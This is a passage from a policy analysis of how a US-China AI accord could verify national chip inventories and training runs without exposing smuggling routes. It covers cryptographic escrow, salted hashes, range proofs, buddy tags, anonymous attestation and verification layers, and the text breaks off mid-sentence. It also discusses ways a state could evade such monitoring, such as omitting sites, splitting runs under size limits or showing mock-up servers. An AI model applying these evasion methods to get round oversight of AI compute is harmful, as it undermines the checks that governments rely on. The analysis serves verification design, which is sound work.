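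The claim that Washington would use accord data to enforce export controls is therefore mostly a Western inference about what China fears. China's past behaviour, including its withdrawal from the TOP500, supports this inference, as do the plans of people who design verification tools. Avellar and Grunewald recommend developing checks for export enforcement partly because the same checks could later monitor an AI agreement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise treats export controls and treaty verification as uses for the same hardware mechanisms. Chinese officials could conclude from these proposals that a tool built for one purpose would serve the other.

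### When monitoring reveals too much

Political scientists have studied the more general problem of why two rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though doing so could often save them money. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the main obstacle is monitoring. A state has to reveal enough to show that it is complying, but doing so may expose weaknesses that its rival can exploit.

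Their model has one state that might secretly arm and another that watches it. The watching state can respond to arming with war, an arms build-up of its own or sanctions. Let τ be the chance that monitoring detects a secret attempt to arm. If τ is too low, the first state will cheat. If monitoring is intrusive enough to make τ very high, the watching state may learn so much that it would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. A deal that relies on inspections is possible only if some level of monitoring satisfies both conditions:

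τ_min ≤ τ ≤ τ_max

The lower limit rises when cheating would succeed quickly or bring a large advantage, and the upper limit falls when a state keeps other secrets close to what inspectors need to see. Coe and Vaynman find that if monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat.

They also explain why some agreements have needed no inspectors. Between the world wars, the great powers were able to limit large warships because spies could count them. The powers failed to agree on broader limits, partly because Britain feared that inspections would reveal how weak its forces were. Satellites can find large AI data centres but can't identify the chips inside, so only an agreement that covered the sites, and not the chips, might need little cooperation.

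A government that refuses access for reasons unrelated to an agreement can still be suspected of violating it, as Iraq was. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein's government feared the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow it. The obstruction left other governments unsure that Iraq had disarmed, which contributed to the 2003 war. China could similarly respect every limit on training but, to protect dealers, refuse to list its chips, and many in Washington would assume that it was hiding a forbidden project.

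Export controls fit the model because sanctions are one of the responses it allows. The harm to China would be much smaller than that from a military attack, so China could tolerate more monitoring than Iraq could. However, it would be unusually hard for inspectors to verify compliance without learning the secret, because the boards they would count carry the maker's name.

The model also assumes that a state gives up the agreement if it exploits what it learns. In this case, BIS could add a Chinese company to the Entity List, or cut off a dealer in Singapore, without breaking a promise about training runs. The United States could therefore use the data and keep the benefits of the agreement, unless the agreement forbade that use or China threatened to leave. Exploitation would be less damaging than in Coe and Vaynman's examples, but more tempting.

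A model with two states also leaves out the foreign companies that sell or rent chips to Chinese users. Su and Jia (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Beyond the trap of the nuclear analogy"), warn that Cold War comparisons can hide the role of other actors in AI. Beijing might care less about a Malaysian data-centre operator losing chips than about losing them at home.

### Putting numbers on the choice

China's choice between declaring honestly and staying out of an accord depends on four quantities. Let V be the value to China of mutual restraint, and C the value of any concessions it receives for taking part. Let p be the chance that the United States uses the data against it, and L the loss if that happens. China gains from an honest declaration if

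V + C > p × L

Only harm that the declaration adds should count towards p and L. If BIS would have caught a dealer anyway, China loses nothing by exposing him.

The numbers in the table are invented to show how the comparison works. The values are in H100e, so a value of 150,000 for restraint means that China would give up that much computing capacity to get it.

| Illustrative values, in H100e unless marked | Heavy reliance on smuggling | More domestic chips |
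|---|---|---|
| Value of mutual restraint (V) | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Concessions (C) | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Chance that the US uses the data (p) | 60 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Loss if it does (L) | 500,000 | 200,000 |
| Expected loss (p × L) | 300,000 | 80,000 |
| Net gain from declaring honestly | −100,000 | 120,000 |

If China relied heavily on smuggled chips, it would refuse to declare unless the United States added concessions worth more than 100,000 H100e or convinced China that p was below 40 per cent. If China made more of its own chips, it would do better to declare honestly than to stay out.

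The value of p is hard to estimate. Washington has been slow to act on some disclosures and has not yet responded to LineShine with a new control. But Congress strongly supports tighter controls. In January 2026, according to Asia Times, the House voted 369 to 22 for a bill to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to chips. Exposing a smuggler would be less controversial than writing a new rule, because the smuggler's sales are already illegal. So p is probably higher for a list of serial numbers than for a national total.

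Analysts disagree even more about V. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that China is behind in AI and would gain from slowing everyone down. Daley also thinks a country that is behind might welcome advance warning of its rival's training runs. Kimmel expects the opposite, pointing out that China is racing to catch up in nuclear weapons instead of negotiating from a weaker position.

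Which of them is right depends partly on the terms. A cap that applied equally to both countries would hold back the United States, which is ahead, so China might value it highly. A freeze on existing compute would preserve the American lead, so China would have little reason to accept the risks of an inventory.

### Why smuggled chips would be the first to go missing

China could also sign the accord and leave some chips out. It would gain little by omitting chips that Nvidia sold lawfully, because the United States already has records of those sales and might notice the gap. Declaring smuggled chips would do China the most harm, and those chips are the hardest for anyone else to count, so an owner who wanted to protect a supplier would omit them first.

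Suppose that most of the expected loss comes from declaring smuggled chips, and let q be the chance that the United States discovers the omission. Assume too that discovery would end the accord before China had benefited from it, and would expose the same information that an honest declaration would have. Omitting the chips would then be worth

(1 − q)(V + C) − q × p × L

If q is 25 per cent, a China that relied heavily on smuggling would gain 75,000 H100e by under-declaring and lose 100,000 by declaring honestly. A China with more domestic chips would gain 130,000 by under-declaring and 120,000 by declaring honestly. Under-declaring would be the better choice in both examples, even though declaring honestly would be better than staying out in the second.

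Better verification would lead China to declare honestly in only one of these cases. If China had more domestic chips, it would prefer honesty once the chance of discovery rose above about 29 per cent. If it relied heavily on smuggling, a chance above 40 per cent would make an incomplete declaration worse for China than having no accord, but an honest one would also be worse than no accord, so China would refuse to sign. To get an honest declaration in that case, the United States would have to offer more or make the data less dangerous to reveal.

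The Chinese government might also submit a false declaration unknowingly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a registry in which owners report their chips and locations to a central regulator and update the entry after each sale. Such a registry could track chips sold after it opened, but its first count would depend on owners reporting the chips they already had. A company with smuggled Blackwells could hide them from Beijing to avoid being added to the Entity List, which is also why Beijing might hide them from Washington.

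The resulting hidden stock could be large enough to undermine the accord. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e is 66 times the 10,000 H100s in the earlier example of a large training run. The smuggled chips are spread among many owners, and it would be hard to bring them all together. But a secret project would need only a small part of them, and inspectors trying to verify a limit on training would have to rule out such a project.

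Export controls would also make it harder to tell why chips were undeclared. Suppose inspectors found 5,000 Blackwells that China had not declared. If China could buy Blackwells freely, the most likely reason for hiding them would be to evade the accord. With the controls in place, the owner might only be protecting the dealer who sold them. The United States could not tell from the chips alone whether it had found a smuggling operation or a forbidden AI project, and Beijing could blame smuggling whether or not that was true.

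Daley describes how this kind of doubt can reinforce itself. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more uncertainty about compliance. Opponents of the agreement cite this uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks, and the fear of spying grows. He compares this with the 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections. An AI accord could similarly cover data centres and training runs but leave out chip inventories.

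### How much would China really lose?

American officials already know much of what an honest declaration would contain, so China would lose little by confirming it. They know about many of China's lawful purchases and cloud rentals, which the House Select Committee on the CCP has examined, and about Megaspeed and the buyer in the Supermicro case.

That argument works well for national totals and lawful purchases but less well for smuggling, because public records understate it, as C4ADS warned. China would most want to protect the dealers who have not been discovered. But the smuggling routes that mattered in 2025 may have closed by the time an accord required an inventory. China's loss would depend on how much it still relied on smugglers then, and on whether it had to declare purchase dates and serial numbers.

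China might also want to show that the controls have failed. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on chips and hardware will not by themselves stop China from developing advanced AI. Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations, would consider loosening the controls in exchange for a safety pact, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. A verified count of Chinese-made chips could strengthen his case, because American officials would find it harder to dismiss a figure their own inspectors had checked than one in a Chinese newspaper.

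The count might instead reveal China's weakness. Feith (2026), in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, said that China's best AI chips were falling further behind American ones, in significant part because of export controls. If he is right, China would be in the position of interwar Britain, whose government resisted inspections that would have revealed its weakness. China can already advertise its successes without an accord, as it did with LineShine. Its best course might be to report its Ascend chips in full and leave out foreign ones, in which case the United States would learn little about smuggling.

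An accord would require American declarations as well. China would learn where the United States keeps its compute and perhaps receive warning of large training runs, which would raise V. The United States also has secrets to protect, since some of its data centres serve military or intelligence agencies. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results still hold when both states can arm.

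But the exchange would be unequal for export controls, because American companies buy their chips lawfully and a US inventory would expose no smugglers. China has other ways to retaliate, such as withholding rare earths, which helped it persuade Washington to resume H20 sales. US officials who expected that response might hesitate to act on what China declared. China could not stop exporting rare earths over every Entity List decision, though, so its leaders would have to judge whether the threat was strong enough to protect a few dealers.

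Growing domestic production is the best reason to expect the risk to fall. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher, told the House Select Committee that China is pursuing its own capabilities at every level from chips to applications. Tang and Tran see no sign that access to H200s has changed that policy. As Huawei replaces Nvidia in Chinese data centres, China would lose less by exposing an Nvidia dealer.

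However, Huawei may need more smuggled memory once its stockpile runs out, and a detailed count of Ascend chips could expose that supply. Some of the risk of declaring would then shift from China's Nvidia chips to its own chips, at least until Chinese companies could make enough memory.

### The American fear that an accord would weaken controls

Many people in Washington have the opposite worry, that China would use an accord, or just the negotiations, to get export controls lifted. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the Biden administration, believes Beijing sees America's wish for talks as a chance to extract concessions and close the gap in AI. According to Domino Theory, he wants the United States to tighten controls while it negotiates. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* describes critics who expect Beijing to use the talks as a pretext to complain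 about the controls.

Dodge and Hochberg oppose any accord. They argue that the United States would obey its terms because American courts enforce treaties, while China would cheat. They want strict controls on chips, cloud access, software and even chips already in use. They may be partly right that China would cheat, but for a reason they do not consider. The stricter the controls, the more China would lose by declaring its smuggled chips.

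Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also ties the talks to the American lead, saying in May that the two countries would not be having the same discussions if China were as far ahead as the United States is. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA Group, thinks openly denying China technology would make technical talks on safety harder. Bessent may be right that China negotiates because it is behind, but Beijing gives up very little by agreeing to talk. It would give up much more by providing an honest inventory if Washington were tightening the controls at the same time.

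American fears would also limit what negotiators could offer. A president who expected accusations of trading away the controls might refuse any concession on chips, which would reduce C. Congress might insist that BIS keep full access to whatever China declared, which would raise p. Both would make China less likely to declare honestly.

Kimmel recommends keeping export controls in the economic talks, where the two governments already discuss them. That would make it harder for China to demand looser controls in exchange for a safety agreement. It would also leave the safety negotiators with less authority to promise that BIS would not use China's declarations.

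## Can chip stocks be declared without exposing where the chips came from?

If American negotiators cannot promise that BIS will ignore China's data, they could ask for data that BIS would find hard to use. Several designs, most of them from nuclear arms control, would let a party show that it has stayed within a limit without revealing which items it owns. These designs would reduce the harm to China if Washington misused a declaration, even if misuse remained just as likely.

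Early proposals for verifying AI agreements would have required far more disclosure. Under the scheme in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), governments would tell an international organisation the location, technical specifications and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a directory that tracks each chip from the factory to its final owner. Investigators in a diversion case try to reconstruct that chain of owners, so an accurate directory would show them which dealers handled the chips.

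### Totals, ranges and size limits

The simplest way to protect suppliers is to declare only a national total in H100e, without identifying chip models, buyers or dealers. But US analysts could still subtract the roughly 1.2 million H100e they can already explain and treat the rest as smuggled.

China could obscure the size of its smuggled stock by declaring only a range. If it declared between 1.5 and 3 million H100e, analysts would do the subtraction and estimate the smuggled stock at between 300,000 and 1.8 million. Epoch AI already estimates it at between 290,000 and 1.6 million, so Washington would learn almost nothing about smuggling.

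A range that wide also weakens the accord. China could double its capacity without leaving the range, so the declaration could support a cap of 3 million H100e but not a limit on yearly growth. A declaration would also reveal more when the total crossed into a new range. If China moved up to the next range in 2028, analysts would know it had passed 3 million since its last declaration.

An accord could instead cover only sites above a certain size. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, a 10-megawatt threshold would exempt sites with fewer than about 7,000 H100s. Washington would learn little new about locations, because satellites already show the largest campuses. Chinese companies could keep smuggled chips at smaller sites without breaking the accord or exposing their dealers.

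Whether the accord could tolerate undeclared small sites depends on how well developers can train a model across several of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) considers only projects that use thousands of chips for months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller ones. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) assumes, more pessimistically, that developers will be able to spread training over many data centres with little loss of efficiency. In that case, a developer could split a forbidden run on 10,000 H100s between two 7-megawatt sites and declare neither, because each would fall under the size limit that protects the dealers.

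### Committing to a full inventory without showing it

A state can also write a complete declaration and keep it sealed. Philippe, Glaser and Felten designed such a scheme for North Korea in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*. The United States wanted a full list of the country's nuclear sites before it would make a deal, and North Korea feared that the list would become a target list if the talks failed. Under the scheme, North Korea would commit to the whole list at the start but reveal it one site at a time. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) had explored the same idea for warheads.

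The scheme relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short code. The same file always gives the same code, and changing one character gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find two files that share a code. A state that publishes the code therefore makes a cryptographic commitment, meaning that it can reveal the file later but cannot replace it with another.

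One code for the whole inventory would force China to open everything or nothing. A hash tree avoids this. Suppose China had four data centres:

1. China hashes each site's record, which gives four codes.
2. It joins the codes for sites 1 and 2 and hashes the pair, then does the same for sites 3 and 4.
3. It hashes those two results together and publishes the final code, called the root.
4. To open site 4, it hands over that site's record, the code for site 3 and the joint code for sites 1 and 2.
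5. US officials recalculate the root and check that it matches the published one.

The officials learn nothing about the other three sites except that China has committed to records for them. The method also works for long lists, because doubling the number of records adds only one to the number of codes needed to open each one. Opening one record from a list of 1,024 sites takes ten codes.

Escrow lets China control when it opens records. China could stop opening them if BIS began to act on them, or delay opening those that would expose a supplier until that supplier no longer mattered. But once China opens a serial number, BIS can use it just as well as one from a published inventory.

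### How many records must inspectors open?

Inspectors can test a long list by opening a few records at random. The arithmetic is the same as for reading serial numbers on randomly chosen chips. Suppose that 10 per cent of the records are false and that inspectors can recognise a false one. If they open 30, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 per cent. The chance is slightly higher for a short list, at about 97 per cent if 20 of 200 records are false.

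| Share of records that are false | 10 opened | 30 opened | 100 opened | 300 opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 10% | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| 5 per cent | 40% | 79% | 99% | Over 99% |
| 10 per cent | 65% | 96% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Sampling is much less effective against a single important lie. If inspectors open a tenth of the records, they have a one-in-ten chance of opening any particular site's record. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, calculate that the penalty would then have to be at least nine times the gain from lying to deter a party that cared only about expected value.

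The choice of records must also be random. Philippe and colleagues note that North Korea might prefer to begin with sites that other countries already know about. Starting there might help diplomacy, but the percentages in the table would no longer apply.

Karamuk and colleagues have written software that lets neither side choose which items the data's owner must open. The owner first registers its commitment with several independent servers. The items are then selected using a random number from a public network, which issues a new one every three seconds. The software is meant for auditing private data, such as test questions for AI models, and they have so far tried it only on local servers connected to the live network.

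They also show why a party must get only one draw. If 10 of 1,000 records are false and inspectors open 100, a cheat escapes 35 per cent of the time. If it can secretly make five commitments and submit the luckiest, it escapes 88 per cent of the time. A state that had to publish one root on an agreed date could not do this. UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute, suggests similarly combining sealed declarations with public random numbers to choose which missile silos a state would show to satellites to prove that they were empty.

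Inspecting the declared records would not reveal sites that China omitted. If China truthfully declared 1,000 sites but left out 200 that held smuggled chips, inspectors could open every record and find nothing wrong. This is a serious weakness, because smuggled chips are the ones China would most want to leave out.

Philippe and colleagues reduce it by giving every place on the map its own position in the tree. They divide North Korea into 151,200 points about a mile apart, and the state commits to either a site record or an empty entry at each point. If the United States suspected a building, it would supply the coordinates and the state would have to open the entry for that location. An empty entry for a building full of chips would show that the state had left the building out from the start. The same grid over China would have about 8 million points, which an ordinary computer could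 process in under a minute.

The United States would still have to find the building by other means and then tell Beijing which building it suspected. Harack and colleagues warn that sharing intelligence can reveal how a government obtained it.

### What the openings would reveal to BIS

Opening records at random to catch false ones can also expose dealers. Suppose a third of the chips in China's inventory were smuggled and inspectors opened 30 randomly chosen serial numbers. About ten would belong to smuggled chips. As in the earlier example of reading ten boards, there would be about an 85 per cent chance that at least one of those chips had come through a route as large as the one in the Supermicro allegations. China could therefore lose a major supplier by opening a tiny fraction of its inventory.

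China could hide much of the information about where its chips came from by making a separate cryptographic commitment to each field of a record. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) describes a system in which a party can, for example, reveal a warhead's location while keeping its components and the names of the staff sealed. China could similarly reveal a site's address and total capacity but not its chip models, serial numbers or purchase dates.

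The fields a country opens can still reveal what is in the fields it keeps sealed. In Perry and Zhukov's system, a reader who learns what happened to a warhead can sometimes work out where it was before, because the treaty's rules allow only certain sequences of events. Chip records would have a simpler version of this problem. If China opened both the number of chips at a site and their total capacity, and the average was 2.5 H100e per chip, analysts would conclude that the chips were Blackwells.

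### Why a plain hash would not hide a serial number

A hash hides a record only if nobody can guess what the record contains. Hashing doesn't hide serial numbers from the manufacturer, which has a list of them. If China published a hash of each chip's serial number, Nvidia could hash every number it had given to a data-centre chip and look for matches. The world has about 20 million frontier AI chips, so at a million hashes a second the search would take about 20 seconds. Each match would identify a chip in China and, through Nvidia's sales records, its first buyer.

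Keeping the list secret would not help much, because a 13-digit serial number has only ten trillion possible values. *Penrose* (2025), a proposal for studying how people use GPUs without identifying their programs, puts the speed of the world's Bitcoin computers at about 10²¹ hashes a second. They could test all ten trillion values in a hundred-millionth of a second.

The remedy is a salt, a long random number that China would add to each record before hashing it:

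code = hash(salt, record)

Nvidia would then have to guess both the serial number and the salt. Karamuk and colleagues use salts of 32 bytes, which have about 10⁷⁷ possible values. Trying them all for a single serial number would take about 10⁴⁸ years at the speed of the Bitcoin network. When China opened a record, it would reveal that record's salt so inspectors could recalculate the code.

Each record needs its own salt, and so does each field that China might open separately. If China used one salt for the whole inventory, it would reveal that salt at the first opening, and Nvidia could then test the rest of the codes in seconds. For this reason, Philippe and colleagues include a random number from the state in each record. They also include a random number from the inspectors, which proves that the state made the commitment after receiving that number.

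Spies could target the salts, because a copy would let them test serial numbers against the records as easily as if there were no salts. If Chinese officials lost the salts, they could never open the records.

The hash function might also turn out to have a weakness. After years of warnings, researchers found two different files with the same code under SHA-1, once a standard function. Perry and Zhukov therefore hash everything twice, with an American function and a Russian one, so a party could replace a record only by breaking both. A US-China accord could pair the American function with SM3, China's national standard.

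### Proving that a total is below a cap

Verifying a cap on national compute requires showing only that the total does not exceed the cap. China could do this with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. A zero-knowledge proof that a hidden number lies between two limits is called a range proof.

China would first commit to the capacity of each site by publishing a code that hides the figure. Anyone could combine these codes into a code for the total capacity, *T*, without learning any of the figures. China would then have to show that the hidden total was no higher than the cap, *M*.

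Suppose the cap was 2 million H100e and the total was 1.86 million. The difference, *M* − *T*, is 140,000, which fits into 21 binary digits. China would commit to each digit, prove that each was a 0 or a 1, and prove that together they represented *M* − *T*. Binary digits cannot add up to a negative number, so China could not produce the proof if its total were above the cap. It would also have to prove that no site's capacity was negative. Otherwise it could invent a site with minus 500,000 H100e and bring almost any total under the cap.

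US analysts could still subtract the chips they can explain from the declared cap, but they would get only an upper limit on smuggling. A cap of 3 million H100e would put that limit at 1.8 million, which is of little use because it is above the top of Epoch AI's range. A cap just above China's real total would reveal almost as much as declaring the total itself.

Negotiators would also have to fix the cap in advance. If the United States could keep asking for proofs at new caps, it could find the total by halving the possible range each time. About 21 answers would reveal the exact total if it were between zero and 2 million H100e.

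Digital currencies already use this mathematics on a large scale. Monero payments, for instance, include range proofs showing that the hidden amounts are valid. Perry and Zhukov's warhead system applies it to arms control. Each time a party moves or services a warhead, it sends a sealed update with a proof that the change follows the treaty's rules. Making a proof took about 33 minutes on a rented server, and checking it took about 23 milliseconds. The team showed a prototype to the State Department in 2023.

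That prototype does not prove a national total, and it hides how many warheads a country has. It would also be slow for individual chips, since at 33 minutes per proof, a thousand servers would need about three weeks to produce proofs for a million chips. China could save most of that time by proving statements about sites instead, or by using a hash function designed for such proofs. Perry and Zhukov expect that such a function would need less than a hundredth as many steps.

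A proof can be mathematically valid even if the figures behind it are false, and this is a greater problem for chips than for warheads. Perry and Zhukov assume that the American and Russian militaries keep accurate databases because an error could mean a lost nuclear weapon. A Chinese company with smuggled Blackwells has an incentive to leave them out of its records. China could therefore prove that its committed total was below the cap even if that total omitted hundreds of thousands of chips.

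### One tag for each server

Inspectors could count the machines and tags at a site to see whether there are more machines than tags. An ordinary tag attached to a machine would let them recognise that machine on later visits and track its movements. A buddy tag is a separate sealed box that the owner keeps near a machine, but it is not tied to any particular one.

Sandia National Laboratories, which does research on US nuclear weapons, first proposed the idea for missiles in the early 1990s. DeLand, Glaser and colleagues (2017), in *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions*, adapted it for warheads. Applied to AI servers, it might work as follows:

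1. The accord sets a limit of 250,000 servers, and the United States gives China that many tags.
2. China keeps one tag at the same site as each server and moves a tag whenever it moves a server to another site.
3. The United States announces an inspection of one site, and from then on nothing may enter or leave.
4. A motion sensor in each tag shows whether anyone has moved it since the announcement.
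5. Inspectors count the servers and the tags, and any server without a tag is evidence of a violation.

Inspectors would learn how many servers the site had but would not need a serial number or a model name. China might not have to declare its total. DeLand and colleagues suggest that parties could agree on a limit without saying how many items they own.

Tagging works well for warheads but less well for computers, because tags count machines without measuring their capacity. A Blackwell chip has more than three times the capacity of Huawei's Ascend 910C. China could replace 910C servers with Blackwell ones, chip for chip, and more than triple the servers' capacity without adding a tag. The accord could require a different tag for each model, but then the tags would reveal how many Blackwells China had.

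The method also depends on inspectors seeing everything at the site. DeLand and colleagues point out that a warhead fits in many more places than a missile does, so inspectors would have to search more rooms and watch the perimeter more closely. A server is even easier to hide. Critics of buddy tags have repeatedly warned that a party could display mock-ups beside its tags and keep the real items elsewhere. Given the replicas alleged in the Supermicro case, inspectors would need to test whether machines work. Tags also cannot reveal a hidden site that inspectors never visit.

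The 2017 prototype tag used a small hobbyist computer, a motion sensor and enough batteries to run for just over a day. Its designers somewhat arbitrarily aimed to detect movements of one metre. One reviewer suggested that satellite positioning might do this for less than $20. Reviewers also warned that it was still difficult to tell deliberate movement from other vibration, which could be a problem in a building full of cooling fans. The team had not yet tried the tags in a realistic exercise or asked anyone to attack them.

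The cost might be manageable. The sensor and the enclosure each cost several thousand dollars. If a tag costs $10,000, that is about 3 per cent of the roughly $300,000 that Sharetronic charged for each of its AI servers, and 250,000 tags would cost $2.5 billion. A later prototype, from the Princeton Program on Science and Global Security (2020), uses motion sensors that are not subject to export controls, which would help because the United States would have to send so many tags to China.

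### Anonymous signatures from chips

A chip can provide evidence that it is genuine by signing a message with a secret key, a process called attestation. According to *Penrose*, each Nvidia H100 has a unique key and an accompanying certificate. The signature therefore identifies the chip as surely as its serial number does.

Group signatures hide which member of a group signed a message. *Scrappy* (2023), a paper on privacy-preserving limits to how often a device can act, explains that each member has its own private key but all share one public key. Anyone can use the public key to check that a member signed the message. A version called direct anonymous attestation hides the signer even from the manager who admits members to the group.

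Inspectors would also need to check that a hundred signatures came from a hundred chips, not from one chip signing a hundred times. Direct anonymous attestation makes this possible by including a label in each signature. Inspectors can tell that two signatures came from the same chip only if both use the same label. Every chip at a site could sign with the label "2027 inspection", and inspectors would discard any duplicates. In 2028 they would use a new label and could not tell which chips they had counted before.

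This technology is mature in ordinary computers. According to *Securing Soft IP Cores in FPGA based Reconfigurable Mobile Heterogeneous Systems* (2019), the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, has standardised it, and small security chips called Trusted Platform Modules have supported it since version 1.2. *A Survey on Hardware Approaches for Remote Attestation in Network Infrastructures* (2020) contrasts it with an older method in which an outside authority certifies each machine and so learns its identity.

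Anonymous credentials would be harder to apply to smuggled AI chips, because the issuer normally checks a chip's unique key before admitting it to the group. If Nvidia were the issuer, it would have to identify a smuggled H100 before giving it a credential. For future chips, Nvidia could issue the credential at the factory, before anyone knew where the chip would go. For the hundreds of thousands of chips already smuggled into China, the parties would need an issuer that both trusted to delete its record of the keys.

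The name of the group could reveal too much. A group for H100s would show that a Chinese site had H100s, and a group for all Nvidia chips would still show which chips were foreign. To hide this, Nvidia and Huawei would have to put their chips into one group, and the US and Chinese governments would both have to be confident that neither company could issue false credentials.

China would also have reason to distrust the hardware. CNAS (2024) promotes security features on chips as a way to detect smuggling into China, so Chinese engineers might suspect that an update for anonymous signing did more than its makers admitted. American officials would have doubts too, because a state that extracted a chip's key could produce signatures without the chip. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, considers today's commercial protections good enough to begin verifying ordinary AI work but would not rely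 on them against a determined effort by the United States or China.

Under a cap, however, a party would gain more by hiding chips than by declaring chips it didn't have, and it could hide a chip by switching it off. Anonymous signatures would be more useful for showing that the servers beside a set of buddy tags contained real chips than for counting a country's whole stock.

### Would private declarations make honesty worthwhile?

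Nobody appears to have tested any of these designs on a national stock of AI chips. Current trials of AI verification are meant instead to check claims about what known machines are doing. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, describes its own pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200s and another company's tests on H100 servers. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for the same purpose, excludes secret data centres from its scope, though its author calls them a "very important, upstream problem".

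The earlier example of China's choice shows how much privacy could achieve without solving that problem. In the case where China relied heavily on smuggled chips, it lost a net 100,000 H100e by declaring honestly and gained 75,000 by leaving chips out of its declaration.

If a sealed inventory, a range proof and limited openings cut the possible loss from 500,000 H100e to 100,000 and nothing else changed, China would gain 140,000 by declaring honestly and 135,000 by leaving chips out. Honesty would be slightly better even though the United States would still have only a 25 per cent chance of discovering an omission. If the loss fell only to 150,000, China would still do better to leave chips out.

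The result therefore depends on keeping the loss very low, and the declaration is only one source of that loss. An inspector checking a sealed figure could still see which chips the site had.

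## Can sites and training runs be checked without identifying the chips?

An accord on AI risk would mainly limit what developers do with their computers, so inspectors could try to check that directly, regardless of where the machines came from. If they could confirm that a Chinese data centre had run only the training its operator declared, it would matter less whether its chips were Blackwells or Ascends. Baker and colleagues say inspectors must confirm four things: that the declared runs happened as described, that those runs obeyed the rules, that known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that no hidden data centres exist.

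The people who design such checks have mostly worried about protecting AI models. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by a Tsinghua University research centre, argues that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. Baker and colleagues regard a declaration of who owns computing power as less sensitive than one about how it is used, because a competitor gains less from it. But for a company with smuggled chips, declaring ownership could be more sensitive. The company could lose a supplier if a check revealed a single serial number, even if its model stayed secret.

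### Six kinds of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, three of which rely on equipment. A complete version of any one layer could in principle be enough for verification on its own, so a state that evaded one would still have to evade the others.

| Layer | What it measures | How ready it is | What it could reveal about the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features on the chip | The code and data the chip runs, in records that the chip signs | Commercial versions exist, but a determined state could probably defeat them | Maker and model, and the individual chip through its signing key |
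| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | Taps for ordinary network links are on sale, but nobody has a complete method for interpreting the traffic | The maker, from its software and cabling; much less if only hashes leave the site |
| Analog sensors | Power, temperature or electromagnetic signals | Power meters are on sale, but turning readings into an amount of computing is an unsolved problem | The rough number of chips, and their generation if the site's capacity is also known |

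Security features on the chip give inspectors the most direct view. One, Confidential Computing, lets several parties feed encrypted data into a program that all of them have inspected. Nvidia and Huawei have both built or announced versions, and the UK AI Security Institute has used the technology in a pilot with Anthropic. But the security record is poor. Intel counted 55 flaws discovered in 2024 across its own and AMD's comparable technologies. Engineers usually cannot repair a flaw in the silicon after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

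Network taps avoid that problem because technicians can add them to existing machines, but the volume of data is hard to handle. Neighbouring AI chips exchange terabytes a second over proprietary links that would need redesigning to take a tap. Links between servers carry about 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so a tap there would have to take random samples or process the data as it passed.

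Power meters are simpler, but a chip can draw a lot of power without doing much useful work. AI chips achieve anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 90 per cent of their peak speed, depending on the task and the quality of the software.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that operators could reduce the measuring needed by dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and a very slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry a chatbot's answers but not the data that chips must exchange during a large training run. Inspectors would check the cables without needing to see any code. This could confirm that a site was only running finished models, but it would not help with a site that had permission to train them.

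The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They need little new technology and could start soonest. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254, so a large secret project would require many people to keep quiet. But a state could use a small, carefully vetted team instead, and it will need fewer people as AI takes over more of the work.

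Interviews with staff could also reveal which chips a site uses, since a technician who installed the servers may remember the model and the dealer. Baker and colleagues would therefore limit interviews to a narrow, agreed list of questions. Intelligence agencies would not accept that limit, but they already look for smuggled chips and would keep doing so even without an accord.

In a joint paper published in November 2026, Shih and colleagues divide verification more broadly into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches. They describe the three as complementary and say that the methods vary in maturity. In the ordinary sense of these words, interviews and inspections are oversight, a cryptographic proof or a repeated calculation is proof, and a network tap is infrastructure. Oversight could begin first, but it is the hardest to carry out without identifying the chips,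 because inspectors remember what they see.

### Checking one training run

Take the earlier example of a run of 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations, on 10,000 H100s for 100 days. Suppose that the developer saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights, every hour. That divides the run into 2,400 segments, which inspectors could check as follows:

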